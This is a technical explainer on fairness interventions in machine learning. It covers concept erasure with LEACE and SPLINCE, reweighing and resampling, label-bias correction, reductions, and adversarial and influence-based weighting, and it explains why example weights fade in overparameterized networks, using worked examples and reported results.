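| LEACE with each person's sex known | $(z_1 - A, z_2)$ | 1 |

The last row shows a variant that Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. It subtracts exactly the bonus or penalty, so it keeps the luck in the first score, but the user has to know the sex of every new person. Ordinary LEACE needs that information only for the data used to work out the formula.

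The guarantee covers only averages, so a cut-off on the scores can still accept the two groups at different rates, as with the prototype encodings. The averages are exactly equal only in the data used to compute the projection, and approximately equal for new people.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the BERT vectors of the biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the projected vectors, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the reduction.

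### Group differences within a label

The gap in true positive rates compares men and women in the same profession, while LEACE equalises the average representations of all men and all women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that, when the label and the attribute are associated, a representation can prevent linear classifiers from predicting the attribute both in the whole population and among people with the same label only if it also loses its linear information about the label.

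The ten job applicants show why. Suppose that a linear score averages 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, among both men and women. The employer accepted 80% of the men and 40% of the women, so the men average 0.8 and the women 0.4. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. The score must then either stop distinguishing accepted from rejected applicants, which makes it useless, or give men and women with the same label different scores, for instance 0.4 higher for women.

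*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured how much hiding an attribute harms the main task, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung shows in 88% of the images with a tube and in 11% of those without. On the representations of one medical image model, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the medical information remained in a form that linear models couldn't use. Attackers who also knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

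The proposed alternative, *task-conditional LEACE*, deletes the group differences within each label and leaves the overall difference alone. With two groups and two labels, it deletes at most two directions. Fitting it needs both the label and the attribute, but applying it to a new image needs neither. The linear classifier's AUC recovered to 0.865, and the attackers' AUC was 0.767, about the same as with LEACE. On 85 pairs of attributes from face photographs, the benefit came mainly from strongly associated pairs, and the average benefit over all pairs did not pass the significance test set in advance.

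Ravfogel and colleagues had already built a similar idea into INLP. For the biographies, they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

### When the choice of projection matters

Every projection that deletes only the direction $c$ turns the two test scores into $(k z_2, z_2)$ for some number $k$. The orthogonal projection has $k = 0$ and LEACE has $k = 1$. A linear classifier trained on any of these results can use only $z_2$, so it will make the same predictions whatever $k$ is. More generally, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions after the last linear layer is refitted without a penalty on its weights, using a loss with a unique minimum. Under these conditions, LEACE's smaller change does not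 affect the predictions.

The choice does matter in two common situations:

- **Refitting with a penalty on large weights.** To multiply $z_2$ by a total of $b$, a classifier that sees $(z_2, z_2)$ can use two weights of $b/2$, whose squares add up to $b^2/2$. With $(0, z_2)$ it needs one weight of $b$ and pays twice the penalty.
- **Leaving the last layer as it was.** A classifier that used only the first score now sees a constant after the orthogonal projection, but sees $z_2$ after LEACE. Large language models usually fall into this category, because refitting their last layer takes too much data and computation.

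For these situations, Holstege and colleagues propose a projection now known as *SPLINCE* (they spell it SPLICE). It has to meet two conditions,

$$P \operatorname{Cov}(Z, A) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \operatorname{Cov}(Z, Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(Z, Y),$$

and among the projections that meet both, it makes the smallest change. The second condition preserves the covariance with the label. Suppose that 75% of the men and 25% of the women have a positive label, and that the label, coded as $\pm 1$, has covariance 1 with the first score and 0.5 with the second. SPLINCE then needs $k \times 0.5 = 1$, so it returns $(2z_2, z_2)$. Its average squared change is 3, more than LEACE's. If the label covaries with the representation in exactly the same direction as the attribute does, no such projection exists.

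In this example, half of the first score's covariance with the label comes from the difference between men's and women's base rates. SPLINCE keeps the full covariance by giving more weight to skill. If the base rates differ because the labels are biased, the amount of covariance it preserves is partly a result of that bias.

Holstege and colleagues tested the projections on the last layer of three Llama language models, without refitting. The prompts were unfinished sentences about people in various professions, and they measured how much more likely the model was to continue with "he" than with "she". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The table shows the factor that multiplies the odds of "he" when one score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

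| Model | Stereotype: original / LEACE / SPLINCE | Fact: original / LEACE / SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 0.85 / 0.79 | 15.71 / 12.14 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 0.88 / 0.81 | 20.2 / 16.32 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 0.88 / 0.82 | 19.02 / 7.68 / 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype's influence and overshot slightly. SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did, but with SPLINCE that influence rose well above its original value on the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third on Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps, and they report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where it can distort the vectors too much.

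Refitting an unpenalised classifier removes SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE, as the theorem predicts. In the chest X-ray experiments, the two methods differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear models.

### Erasing at every layer

Later layers of a language model can rebuild a concept from information that a linear projection leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They work from the first layer to the last and compute each projection from the edited output of the layer before, because an edit at one layer changes everything after it. INLP removes too many dimensions to be used this way. In a single layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still do better than guessing.

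Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model relies heavily on this information. Using an orthogonal projection instead raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a model that uses only word frequencies. That projection would therefore have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

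LEACE can also lengthen some vectors, and in a few models these vectors grew at each layer until the calculation broke down. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from growing. The mixture still hides the concept, because both maps send $c$ to zero.

### Nonlinear erasure and its limits

Neural networks can recover group information that linear classifiers can't. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which applied LEACE to face photographs, linear attackers reached average AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

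One response is to put a neural network inside INLP's loop. *Shielded Representations* trains a network to predict the attribute, then moves each vector to where a linear approximation of the network, taken at the original vector, gives both values equal probability. Other researchers use a *kernel*, a nonlinear measure of similarity, to map the vectors into a larger space and erase the attribute linearly there. According to Belrose and colleagues, an eraser built for one kernel does not protect well against others. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every attacker without wrecking the representation, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and nobody could find it to remove it.

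*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described the general problem as largely open. Since then, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, have introduced a method that removes nonlinear dependence gradually, so they can plot how much useful information is lost along the way. The method achieved better trade-offs between erasure and useful information than earlier methods. Representations from more capable models, which keep different concepts more separate, lost less useful information.

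*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a guarantee against nonlinear attackers under two conditions. The new representation must be independent of the attribute, so that no classifier can recover the attribute from it. A decoder given both the new representation and the attribute must also be able to reconstruct the original, so that the other information is preserved. Training can only approximate independence, and the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse.

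Even a perfect method has to lose something. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much it can keep. Let $Z$ be the original representation and $Z'$ the edited one, computed from $Z$ alone. If $Z'$ reveals nothing about $A$, then

$$I(Z'; Z) = I(Z'; A) + I(Z'; Z \mid A) = 0 + I(Z'; Z \mid A) \le H(Z \mid A).$$

The left side is the information that the edited representation keeps. The right side is the *conditional entropy*, the amount still unknown about a person's representation once their group is known. Suppose there are eight equally common representations, four of which occur only among men and four only among women. Identifying one of the eight takes 3 bits, and the person's sex supplies one of them, so perfect erasure can keep at most 2 bits. Numbering the four representations in each group from 1 to 4 and releasing only the number reaches this limit.

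The limit is not always reachable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives its erasure functions for a finite set of representations, none of which occurs in more than one group. If the representations are not equally common, matching them optimally is NP-hard, although a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum.

The bound also doesn't determine which man and which woman should share a number. Any pairing of the four male representations with the four female ones keeps 2 bits, including one that gives the most qualified man the same number as the least qualified woman. A classifier trained on the numbers would have to treat those two people alike.

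## Reweighting: keeping every record and changing how much it counts

The methods so far replace a label, a feature or the whole encoding. Reweighting changes only the weights $w_i$ in the training loss, so a record with a weight of 2 counts as much as two copies of it.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders proposed a formula for the weights that they call *reweighing*. If sex and outcome were unrelated, the share of applicants who are both female and accepted would be the share of women times the share of accepted applicants. Reweighing divides this expected share by the observed one:

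$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)} = \frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y \mid A=a)}.$$

In the second form, the weight is how common an outcome is overall, divided by how common it is in the person's group. For the ten job applicants:

| | Applicants | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
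| Accepted men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

Accepted applicants now make up 3/5 of the total weight in each group, so the weighted gap is zero. This works for any dataset in which every combination of group and outcome occurs, because the total weight of each combination is $n\,P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)$. The weighted size of each group and the overall acceptance rate also stay the same. On Census Income, about 11% of the women and 30% of the men have the high-income label, so a high-earning woman gets a weight of about 2.2 and a high-earning man about 0.8.

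As with relabelled data, the classifier's predictions still need checking. Naive Bayes without the sex column left a parity gap of 20 points among the ten applicants. Refitting it with the weights and the same smoothing raises the prediction for the woman in row 7 from 54% to 69% and lowers the prediction for the man in row 4 from 54% to 44%. The classifier then accepts three applicants of each sex. These two are also the people whose labels massaging flipped, although reweighing uses no scores.

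The classifier now rejects the man in row 4 because he resembles the rejected man in row 5, whose record counts double after reweighing. Both are non-native applicants for healthcare jobs. The man in row 4 was the only non-native applicant the classifier had accepted, so it now accepts all six native applicants and none of the four non-native ones. The women in rows 6 and 9 stay at about 3%. Every rejected woman gets the same weight, so reweighing can't give more weight to the ones whom the employer treated worst.

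### Resampling

For learners that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders turn the weights into numbers of copies. The ten applicants should include three accepted women, two rejected women, three accepted men and two rejected men, and there are two ways to reach these counts.

*Uniform sampling* draws the required number of records at random from each of the four cells, with replacement. If three records are drawn from the four accepted men, each man has a probability of $(3/4)^3$, or 42%, of being left out. On average the result matches reweighing, but a single draw adds noise, especially in small cells.

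*Preferential sampling* uses a ranker, as massaging does, and duplicates or deletes the borderline cases first. Here it duplicates the lowest-scoring accepted woman (row 8) and the only rejected man (row 5). It deletes the rejected woman in row 7 and the accepted man in row 4, the two records that massaging would relabel. The method avoids giving anyone a false outcome, but it doesn't keep every record.

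On the Census Income dataset, preferential sampling cut the parity gap of a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier from 17.93 points to 0.11. For a decision tree, the gap fell from 16.48 points to 3.32, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

### A model of the biased labeller

Reweighing balances the label totals, but that alone is no reason to expect the classifier to resemble one trained on unbiased labels. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give conditions under which training with weights does produce such a classifier.

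They suppose that each person with features $x$ has a true chance $t(x)$ of a positive label, and that these true chances satisfy the fairness measure, for example parity. Nobody observes them. The recorded labels come from a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased, and whose chance of recording a positive label is $b(x)$. The assumption is that $b$ is as close to $t$ as it can be, given the size of the bias:

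$$\min_b\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b(x)\,\|\,t(x)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[b(x)\mid A=a\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[b(x)\big] = \varepsilon_a \ \text{ for each group } a.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the amount by which the labeller favours or disfavours group $a$. To solve this, add a multiplier $\lambda_a$ for each group's constraint and set the derivative for each person to zero. The result is

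$$\log\frac{b(x)}{1-b(x)} = \log\frac{t(x)}{1-t(x)} - \lambda_a,$$

where $\lambda_a$ absorbs the constants. The labeller therefore multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, $e^{-\lambda_a}$. To undo this, training multiplies the odds by $e^{\lambda_a}$, which takes only two weights per group:

$$w = \frac{e^{\lambda_a}}{1+e^{\lambda_a}} \ \text{ for positive labels}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda_a}} \ \text{ for negative labels}.$$

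Suppose that the labeller halves every woman's odds, so $e^{\lambda_a}=2$ for women. Their positive labels get a weight of 2/3 and their negative labels 1/3:

| Woman's true chance | Chance of a positive record | Average weight of positives | Average weight of negatives | Share positive, weighted | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% | 0.444 | 0.111 | 80% | 0.556 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 | 50% | 0.444 |
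| 20% | 11.1% | 0.074 | 0.296 | 20% | 0.370 |

The weighted data have the true chances again. But the last column is uneven, so women with good prospects count for more than women with poor ones. If the labeller treats men correctly, each man has a total weight of 0.5. Jiang and Nachum's first theorem states this trade in general. For any loss $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim b(x)}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big] = C\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde P,\;y\sim t(x)}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

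Training the classifier $h$ on the weighted, biased labels is equivalent to training it on the true labels with people drawn from a shifted distribution $\tilde P$. The constant $C$ doesn't affect which classifier is best.

A second theorem shows that the shift stops mattering if the classifier is flexible enough and the data are plentiful, because such a classifier fits the true probabilities everywhere. The proven rate is very slow, however. The bound on the squared error shrinks like $n^{-1/(4+2D)}$ for $D$ features, so with ten features, halving the bound takes $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, times as much data. The rate is faster if the data actually vary in fewer than $D$ dimensions. A logistic regression is not flexible in this sense, so the shift may still affect its results.

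### Finding the weights by retraining

Since nobody knows how biased the labeller was, Jiang and Nachum find the $\lambda_a$ by trial:

1. Give every record the same weight and train a classifier.
2. For each group, measure $\Delta_a$, its rate of positive predictions minus the overall rate.
3. Subtract $\eta\,\Delta_a$ from $\lambda_a$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Compute the new weights and retrain.
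5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

A first classifier that reproduces the labels of the ten applicants accepts 40% of the women against 60% overall, so $\Delta$ is −0.2 for women and +0.2 for men. With $\eta = 1$, the weights become 0.55 for accepted women and rejected men, and 0.45 for rejected women and accepted men. If the gap in acceptance rates persists, the next round moves the weights further apart. Reweighing sets its weights once, from the labels, whereas this loop keeps adjusting them until the predictions are balanced.

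Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on the true labels. Jiang and Nachum use the recorded labels instead, which weakens the case for their method when those labels are badly biased.

They tested the loop with logistic regression, 100 rounds and a step size of 1 on every dataset. The "violation" is the difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate:

| Dataset | Error, before / after | Parity violation, before / after |
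|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 14.15% / 16.51% | 0.1173 / 0.0037 |
| Bank marketing | 9.41% / 9.63% | 0.0349 / 0.0056 |
| German credit | 24.85% / 25.15% | 0.0766 / 0.0137 |
| COMPAS | 31.49% / 35.44% | 0.2045 / 0.0155 |
| Communities and Crime | 11.62% / 30.06% | 0.4211 / 0.0107 |

On Census Income, using a separate cut-off for each group gave a similar error of 16.60% but a larger violation of 0.0129. Aiming for equal opportunity instead of parity sacrificed much less accuracy, with an error of 14.46% and a violation of 0.0092.

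The small violation in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the loop's classifier was no more accurate than one that puts every community in the low-crime class. The task is to recognise the communities in the top 30% for crime, so a classifier that does this has an error of about 30% and no violation.

These errors are also measured against the recorded labels, which the theory assumes to be wrong, so a higher error could mean a better classifier. To avoid this problem, Jiang and Nachum corrupted labels themselves. They changed 20% of the training labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to "2", and set the loop's target to predicting "2" for 10% of images, the correct rate. A neural network trained on the corrupted labels classified 88.18% of the test images correctly without the weights and 97.00% with them. A network trained on the true labels got 97.85%.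 This is strong evidence that weights can correct for a known amount of mislabelling. In a hiring dataset nobody knows the correct rate, so the method has to assume parity instead.

### How realistic is the labeller?

That assumption is the most important one, and the data can't confirm it. If men and women really differ in the outcome, the loop computes the same weights as it would if an employer's prejudice had caused the difference, and the weights then add a bias instead of removing one.

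The second assumption is that the labeller changes everyone's odds in a group by the same factor. This resembles the fixed penalty in the model behind massaging, since dividing the odds by 2 subtracts a fixed amount from their logarithm. Halving the odds again hurts borderline cases most, lowering a woman's chance from 50% to 33% but only from 99% to 98%. If an employer was harsher on some women than on others, the assumption again fails, and the weights would correct too little for some women and too much for others.

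A single weight also can't exactly undo the errors of a labeller who overlooks qualified women at random. If half of the women's positive labels are randomly changed to negative, a true chance of 90% becomes 45%, which divides the odds by 11, while a true chance of 50% becomes 25%, which divides them by 3. Classification takes less precision, though, because each estimate only has to fall on the correct side of one half.

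*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) works out how much less. Suppose that 90% of the women whom the best classifier would accept have a true positive label, as do 10% of those it would reject. After the random loss of half the positive labels, these figures are 45% and 5%, so a classifier trained on the records would reject everyone. Now multiply the weight of women's positive labels by $Z$. The classifier makes the right decisions if

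$$0.45\,Z > 0.55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05\,Z < 0.95,$$

so any $Z$ between 1.22 and 19 will do. The proposed $Z$ is the one that gives women the same weighted base rate as men. If that rate is 50%, $Z$ is 3, well inside the range.

The margin is wide only because there are just two kinds of women, both far from the boundary. If women's true chances instead took every value and the men's base rate were 30%, $Z$ would be 2.43 and the classifier would accept only women whose true chance is above 58%. It would wrongly reject those between 50% and 58%, which is still far better than rejecting everyone. The calculation also requires the two groups to have equal true base rates, as Jiang and Nachum's does.

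The digits experiment also does not fit the model's assumptions. A clear "7" has no chance of being a "2", and multiplying odds of zero by any factor leaves them at zero, yet a fifth of such images received that label. The weights still worked, which suggests the method tolerates some departure from its assumptions.

### Reductions: a sequence of weighted problems

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) look for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy a fairness measure, without relying on a theory of how the bias arose. They show that an ordinary learner can find this classifier by solving a sequence of weighted problems.

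For parity, the idea is to put a price on accepting people from the favoured group. When the two groups are equally large, accepting a man costs an extra $\delta$ and accepting a woman earns a discount of $\delta$, on top of the usual cost of 1 for a wrong prediction. (With unequal groups, the smaller group gets the larger adjustment.) Each record then has a cost $C^0$ for predicting rejection and a cost $C^1$ for predicting acceptance. Only the difference between them matters, so the learner can treat the record as having

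$$\text{label } 1 \text{ if } C^0 \ge C^1 \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad \text{weight } |C^0 - C^1|.$$

For the ten applicants, two values of $\delta$ give:

| | $\delta=0.5$: weight, label | $\delta=1.2$: weight, label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 1.5, accept | 2.2, accept |
| Rejected women | 0.5, reject | 0.2, **accept** |
| Accepted men | 0.5, accept | 0.2, **reject** |
| Rejected men | 1.5, reject | 2.2, reject |

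At $\delta = 0.5$ this is pure reweighting, because every label stays as recorded. A rejected woman's weight is $1-\delta$, which becomes negative once $\delta$ exceeds 1. The learner can't use a negative weight directly, but there is an equivalent problem without one. Under 0-1 loss, which counts wrong predictions, a prediction is either wrong for a label or wrong for its opposite, so

$$\mathbf 1[\hat y \ne y] = 1 - \mathbf 1[\hat y \ne 1-y].$$

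Multiplying both sides by $-0.2$ gives

$$-0.2\cdot\mathbf 1[\hat y \ne y] = 0.2\cdot\mathbf 1[\hat y \ne 1-y] - 0.2.$$

A weight of −0.2 on "reject" is therefore a weight of 0.2 on "accept" plus a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of classifier. Replacing negative weights this way turns reweighting into relabelling. In the table, every woman's label is now "accept" and every man's "reject", and the original outcomes affect only the sizes of the weights. The equivalence is exact only for 0-1 loss. The logistic loss that many learners minimise has no upper limit, so a learner could keep lowering a negatively weighted record's contribution indefinitely. Flipping the label and making the weight positive avoids this.

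A classifier that can match every training label has no errors to trade, so its predictions don't change unless $\delta$ is above 1. The same problem comes up again with large neural networks. Jiang and Nachum's weights always lie between 0 and 1, so their method never relabels anyone, but it also can't go past $\delta = 1$.

To find the right prices, Agarwal and colleagues set up a game between the learner and a second player who sets them:

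1. Start with prices that cancel out, so the first classifier is an ordinary one.
2. Measure how far its predictions violate the fairness measure.
3. Raise the price of whatever it violates, by a rule that multiplies prices instead of adding to them.
4. Turn the prices into weights and labels, and retrain.
5. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small amount against the average of the other's past choices.

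The method keeps all the classifiers from these rounds and picks one at random to make the prediction for each new person. Choosing at random makes it possible to meet a target exactly. If one classifier favours men by 20 points and another favours women by 10, using the first a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time gives a gap of zero. As with randomised encodings, two identical applicants can get different answers.

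To get a single fixed classifier, one can try a grid of penalties for violating the fairness constraints and keep the best resulting classifier. With two groups, parity requires a search over one number. With four groups, it requires three numbers, and equalized odds requires six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider computationally impractical. Their guarantee of the lowest training error assumes that the learner solves each weighted problem exactly, but they used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which do so only approximately.

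In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, the reduction matched or beat the other methods, up to statistical uncertainty. No other method had both fewer errors and a smaller gap than Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, but reweighing often left a substantial gap. One likely reason, which Agarwal and colleagues note, is that reweighing amounts to trying one point in the search for equalized odds, not parity, without checking the result. For the ten applicants, its weights are equivalent to lowering the penalty for accepting a woman by 0.5 if the employer accepted her and by 0.33 if it rejected her, and raising the penalty for accepting a man by 0.25 if the employer accepted him and by 1 if it rejected him. These changes belong to the search for equalized odds because they depend on the label as well as the group.

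### Weights from an adversary

An adversary can also set the weights. Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020), in *FAIR*, train three neural networks together. One predicts the label from the features, one predicts the sensitive attribute from the features, and one gives each record a weight $w_x$ between 0 and 1. The objective is

$$\min_{w,\,\phi}\ \max_{\psi}\ \sum_{(x,y,a)} w_x\big[\alpha \log P_\psi(a\mid x) - \log P_\phi(y \mid x)\big],$$

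so a record loses weight if its features reveal the person's sex but don't help predict the label.

Petrović and colleagues prove that the best weight for a record is either 0 or 1, except in the rare case of a tie. The method keeps a record if

$$\frac{\log P_\phi(y\mid x)}{\log P_\psi(a\mid x)} < \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the method keeps a record if the ratio of its label log loss to its sex log loss is below 1. If the networks give a person's actual label a probability of 90% and their actual sex 60%, the ratio is 0.21 and the method keeps the record. If they give the label 60% and the sex 95%, the ratio is 10 and the method discards it. At $\alpha = 0$ the method discards every record, and as $\alpha$ grows it keeps more records until it keeps them all.

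The rule is therefore closer to choosing whom to leave out than to weighting. As a side effect, it will tend to drop people in Census Income whose relationship column contains "Husband" or "Wife". It also drops people whose outcomes are hard to predict, which makes outcomes look easier to predict in the remaining data than they are in the population.

On Census Income, one version of FAIR reached an AUC of 0.881 with a parity gap of 0.092, while a neural network with reweighing had the same gap at an AUC of 0.824. Reweighing did better on equalized odds. The average of its two gaps was 0.015 at an AUC of 0.851, and no version of FAIR with a similar AUC got below 0.048. Petrović and colleagues favour the method that contributes the most models to the set of best trade-offs, but FAIR had many more chances to appear in that set because it had four versions with eight settings each.

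Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use an adversary for a different problem, in which the sensitive attribute is not recorded. Their adversary uses only the other features and the labels, and raises the weight of regions where the classifier does badly, to improve performance for the worst-off group. AUC for that group rose notably on several datasets. The method does not correct biased labels, because extra weight on poorly predicted records makes the learner fit their labels more closely, including the wrong ones.

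### Weights from influence estimates

A more recent approach estimates what each record does to each group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, train an ordinary classifier and then use an *influence function*, which approximates how the model would change without a given record, to avoid retraining once per record. The effect of removing record $z$ on the total loss of group $a$ is about

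$$I_a(z) = \sum_{j \in a} \nabla \ell(z_j)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z),$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss on one record and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If $I_0(z)$ is negative and $I_1(z)$ is positive, removing the record would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the other.

One version of IFFair gives all such records the same reduced weight, and searches for the value that shrinks the fairness gaps most without lowering accuracy beyond a set limit. The other gives each record its own reduction, choosing the smallest total reduction that achieves a required share of the estimated improvement in fairness while also constraining the effect on overall loss. Both versions can only lower weights, and both then retrain the classifier once.

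With logistic regression on seven datasets and four fairness measures, the version with individual weights improved 19 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure by more than half. IFFair had a smaller gap than the competing method in 254 of 304 comparisons, but this count doesn't reflect the size of the differences, and some gains were modest. With a neural network on Census Income, for example, the parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.173 and the equalized-odds gap from 0.202 to 0.142, while accuracy stayed at 84%.

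A cruder rule weights each record in inverse proportion to how common its combination of group and label is. It cut the equalized-odds gap further, to 0.109, but accuracy fell to 80%. The rule resembles reweighing but also makes positive and negative labels equally common, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy.

The same experiments showed that Jiang and Nachum's loop can sharply reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues ran it with parity as the target on a dataset of medical spending, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 55.8%.

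### What the learner has to provide

Kamiran and Calders's weights suit a black-box learner because they ask so little of it. The learner has to accept one number per record, and if it can't, resampling removes even that requirement. The other methods ask for more:

| Method | What the learner must allow | Training runs | What the user sets | What goes into use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights | 1 | Nothing | One ordinary classifier |
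| Resampling | Nothing special | 1 | Nothing, or a ranker | One ordinary classifier |
| Retraining loop | Weights | 101 with the published settings | Step size and number of rounds | One ordinary classifier |
| Reduction | Weights and changed labels | One per round | Largest acceptable violation | A random mix, or one classifier from a grid |
| FAIR | Joint training with two other networks | 1 | The threshold $\alpha$ | The label-predicting network |
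| IFFair | Access to gradients and second derivatives | 2 | Limits on fairness and accuracy | One ordinary classifier |

FAIR and IFFair therefore use the learner's internals. For neural networks, IFFair must also restrict its estimates to the last layer, because inverting $H$ requires a convex loss.

The weights are used only in training. The classifier takes new applicants' features in their original form, with no repair, encoder or projection, and its user doesn't need to know anyone's sex unless the classifier takes it as an input. Anyone who trains on the same records to predict something else has to compute new weights, because the old ones balance only the label used to compute them.

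## Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

Large neural networks often have more parameters than there are training examples. Such *overparameterized* models can match every training label, and when they do, reweighting has no training errors to shift from some examples to others. Example weights therefore matter early in training but can stop mattering later.

### What a weight does to the margin

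The *margin* $m$ of a training example measures how strongly the classifier's score favours the recorded label. It is positive if the prediction is right. Most classifiers minimise the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is almost equal to $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is large. With an exponential, a weight can move into the exponent:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

A weight of 4 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 1.4 from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 2 and a very small one when they are around 100. Margins keep growing during training because a classifier that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores.

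Suppose that an employer accepted one applicant with a test score of 1 and rejected one with a score of 0. A classifier accepts anyone for whom $ax+b$ is positive, and the accepted applicant has weight $w$. The loss is $w\,e^{-(a+b)} + e^{b}$. For a given slope $a$, the best $b$ puts the cut-off at

$$x^* = \frac12 - \frac{\log w}{2a}.$$

| Slope $a$ | Cut-off, weight 1 | Cut-off, weight 4 | Cut-off, weight 256 |
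|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.89 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

As training raises the slope, the cut-off drifts back to the midpoint whatever the weight. The midpoint is the *max-margin* boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest example on each side. Its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

### Experiments and proofs

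Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also happens in realistic networks. They trained a network to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights changed the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) they had no clear relation to that share. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated because each weighting's prediction was a majority vote of nine networks, which smooths out chance differences.

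The effect of the weights took a long time to fade, however. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, and with the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so they would still see the weights' effect.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, showed that large networks can do worse than small ones on rare groups, even with reweighting. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. They weighted each photograph in inverse proportion to the frequency of its combination of sex and hair colour, and measured *worst-group error*, the highest error rate among the four combinations. The narrowest network had a worst-group error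 of 25.6% on test images. Wide networks made no errors in training, but their worst-group error on test images rose above 60%, even though their average error fell.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to how much a network has to memorise. Their second dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. A network that relies on the background only has to memorise those 240, while a network that relies on the bird has to memorise every bird that is hard to recognise. Training favours the solution with less to memorise. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the max-margin classifier can misclassify at least two thirds of some group under conditions where a weighted model without the capacity to memorise misclassifies less than a quarter.

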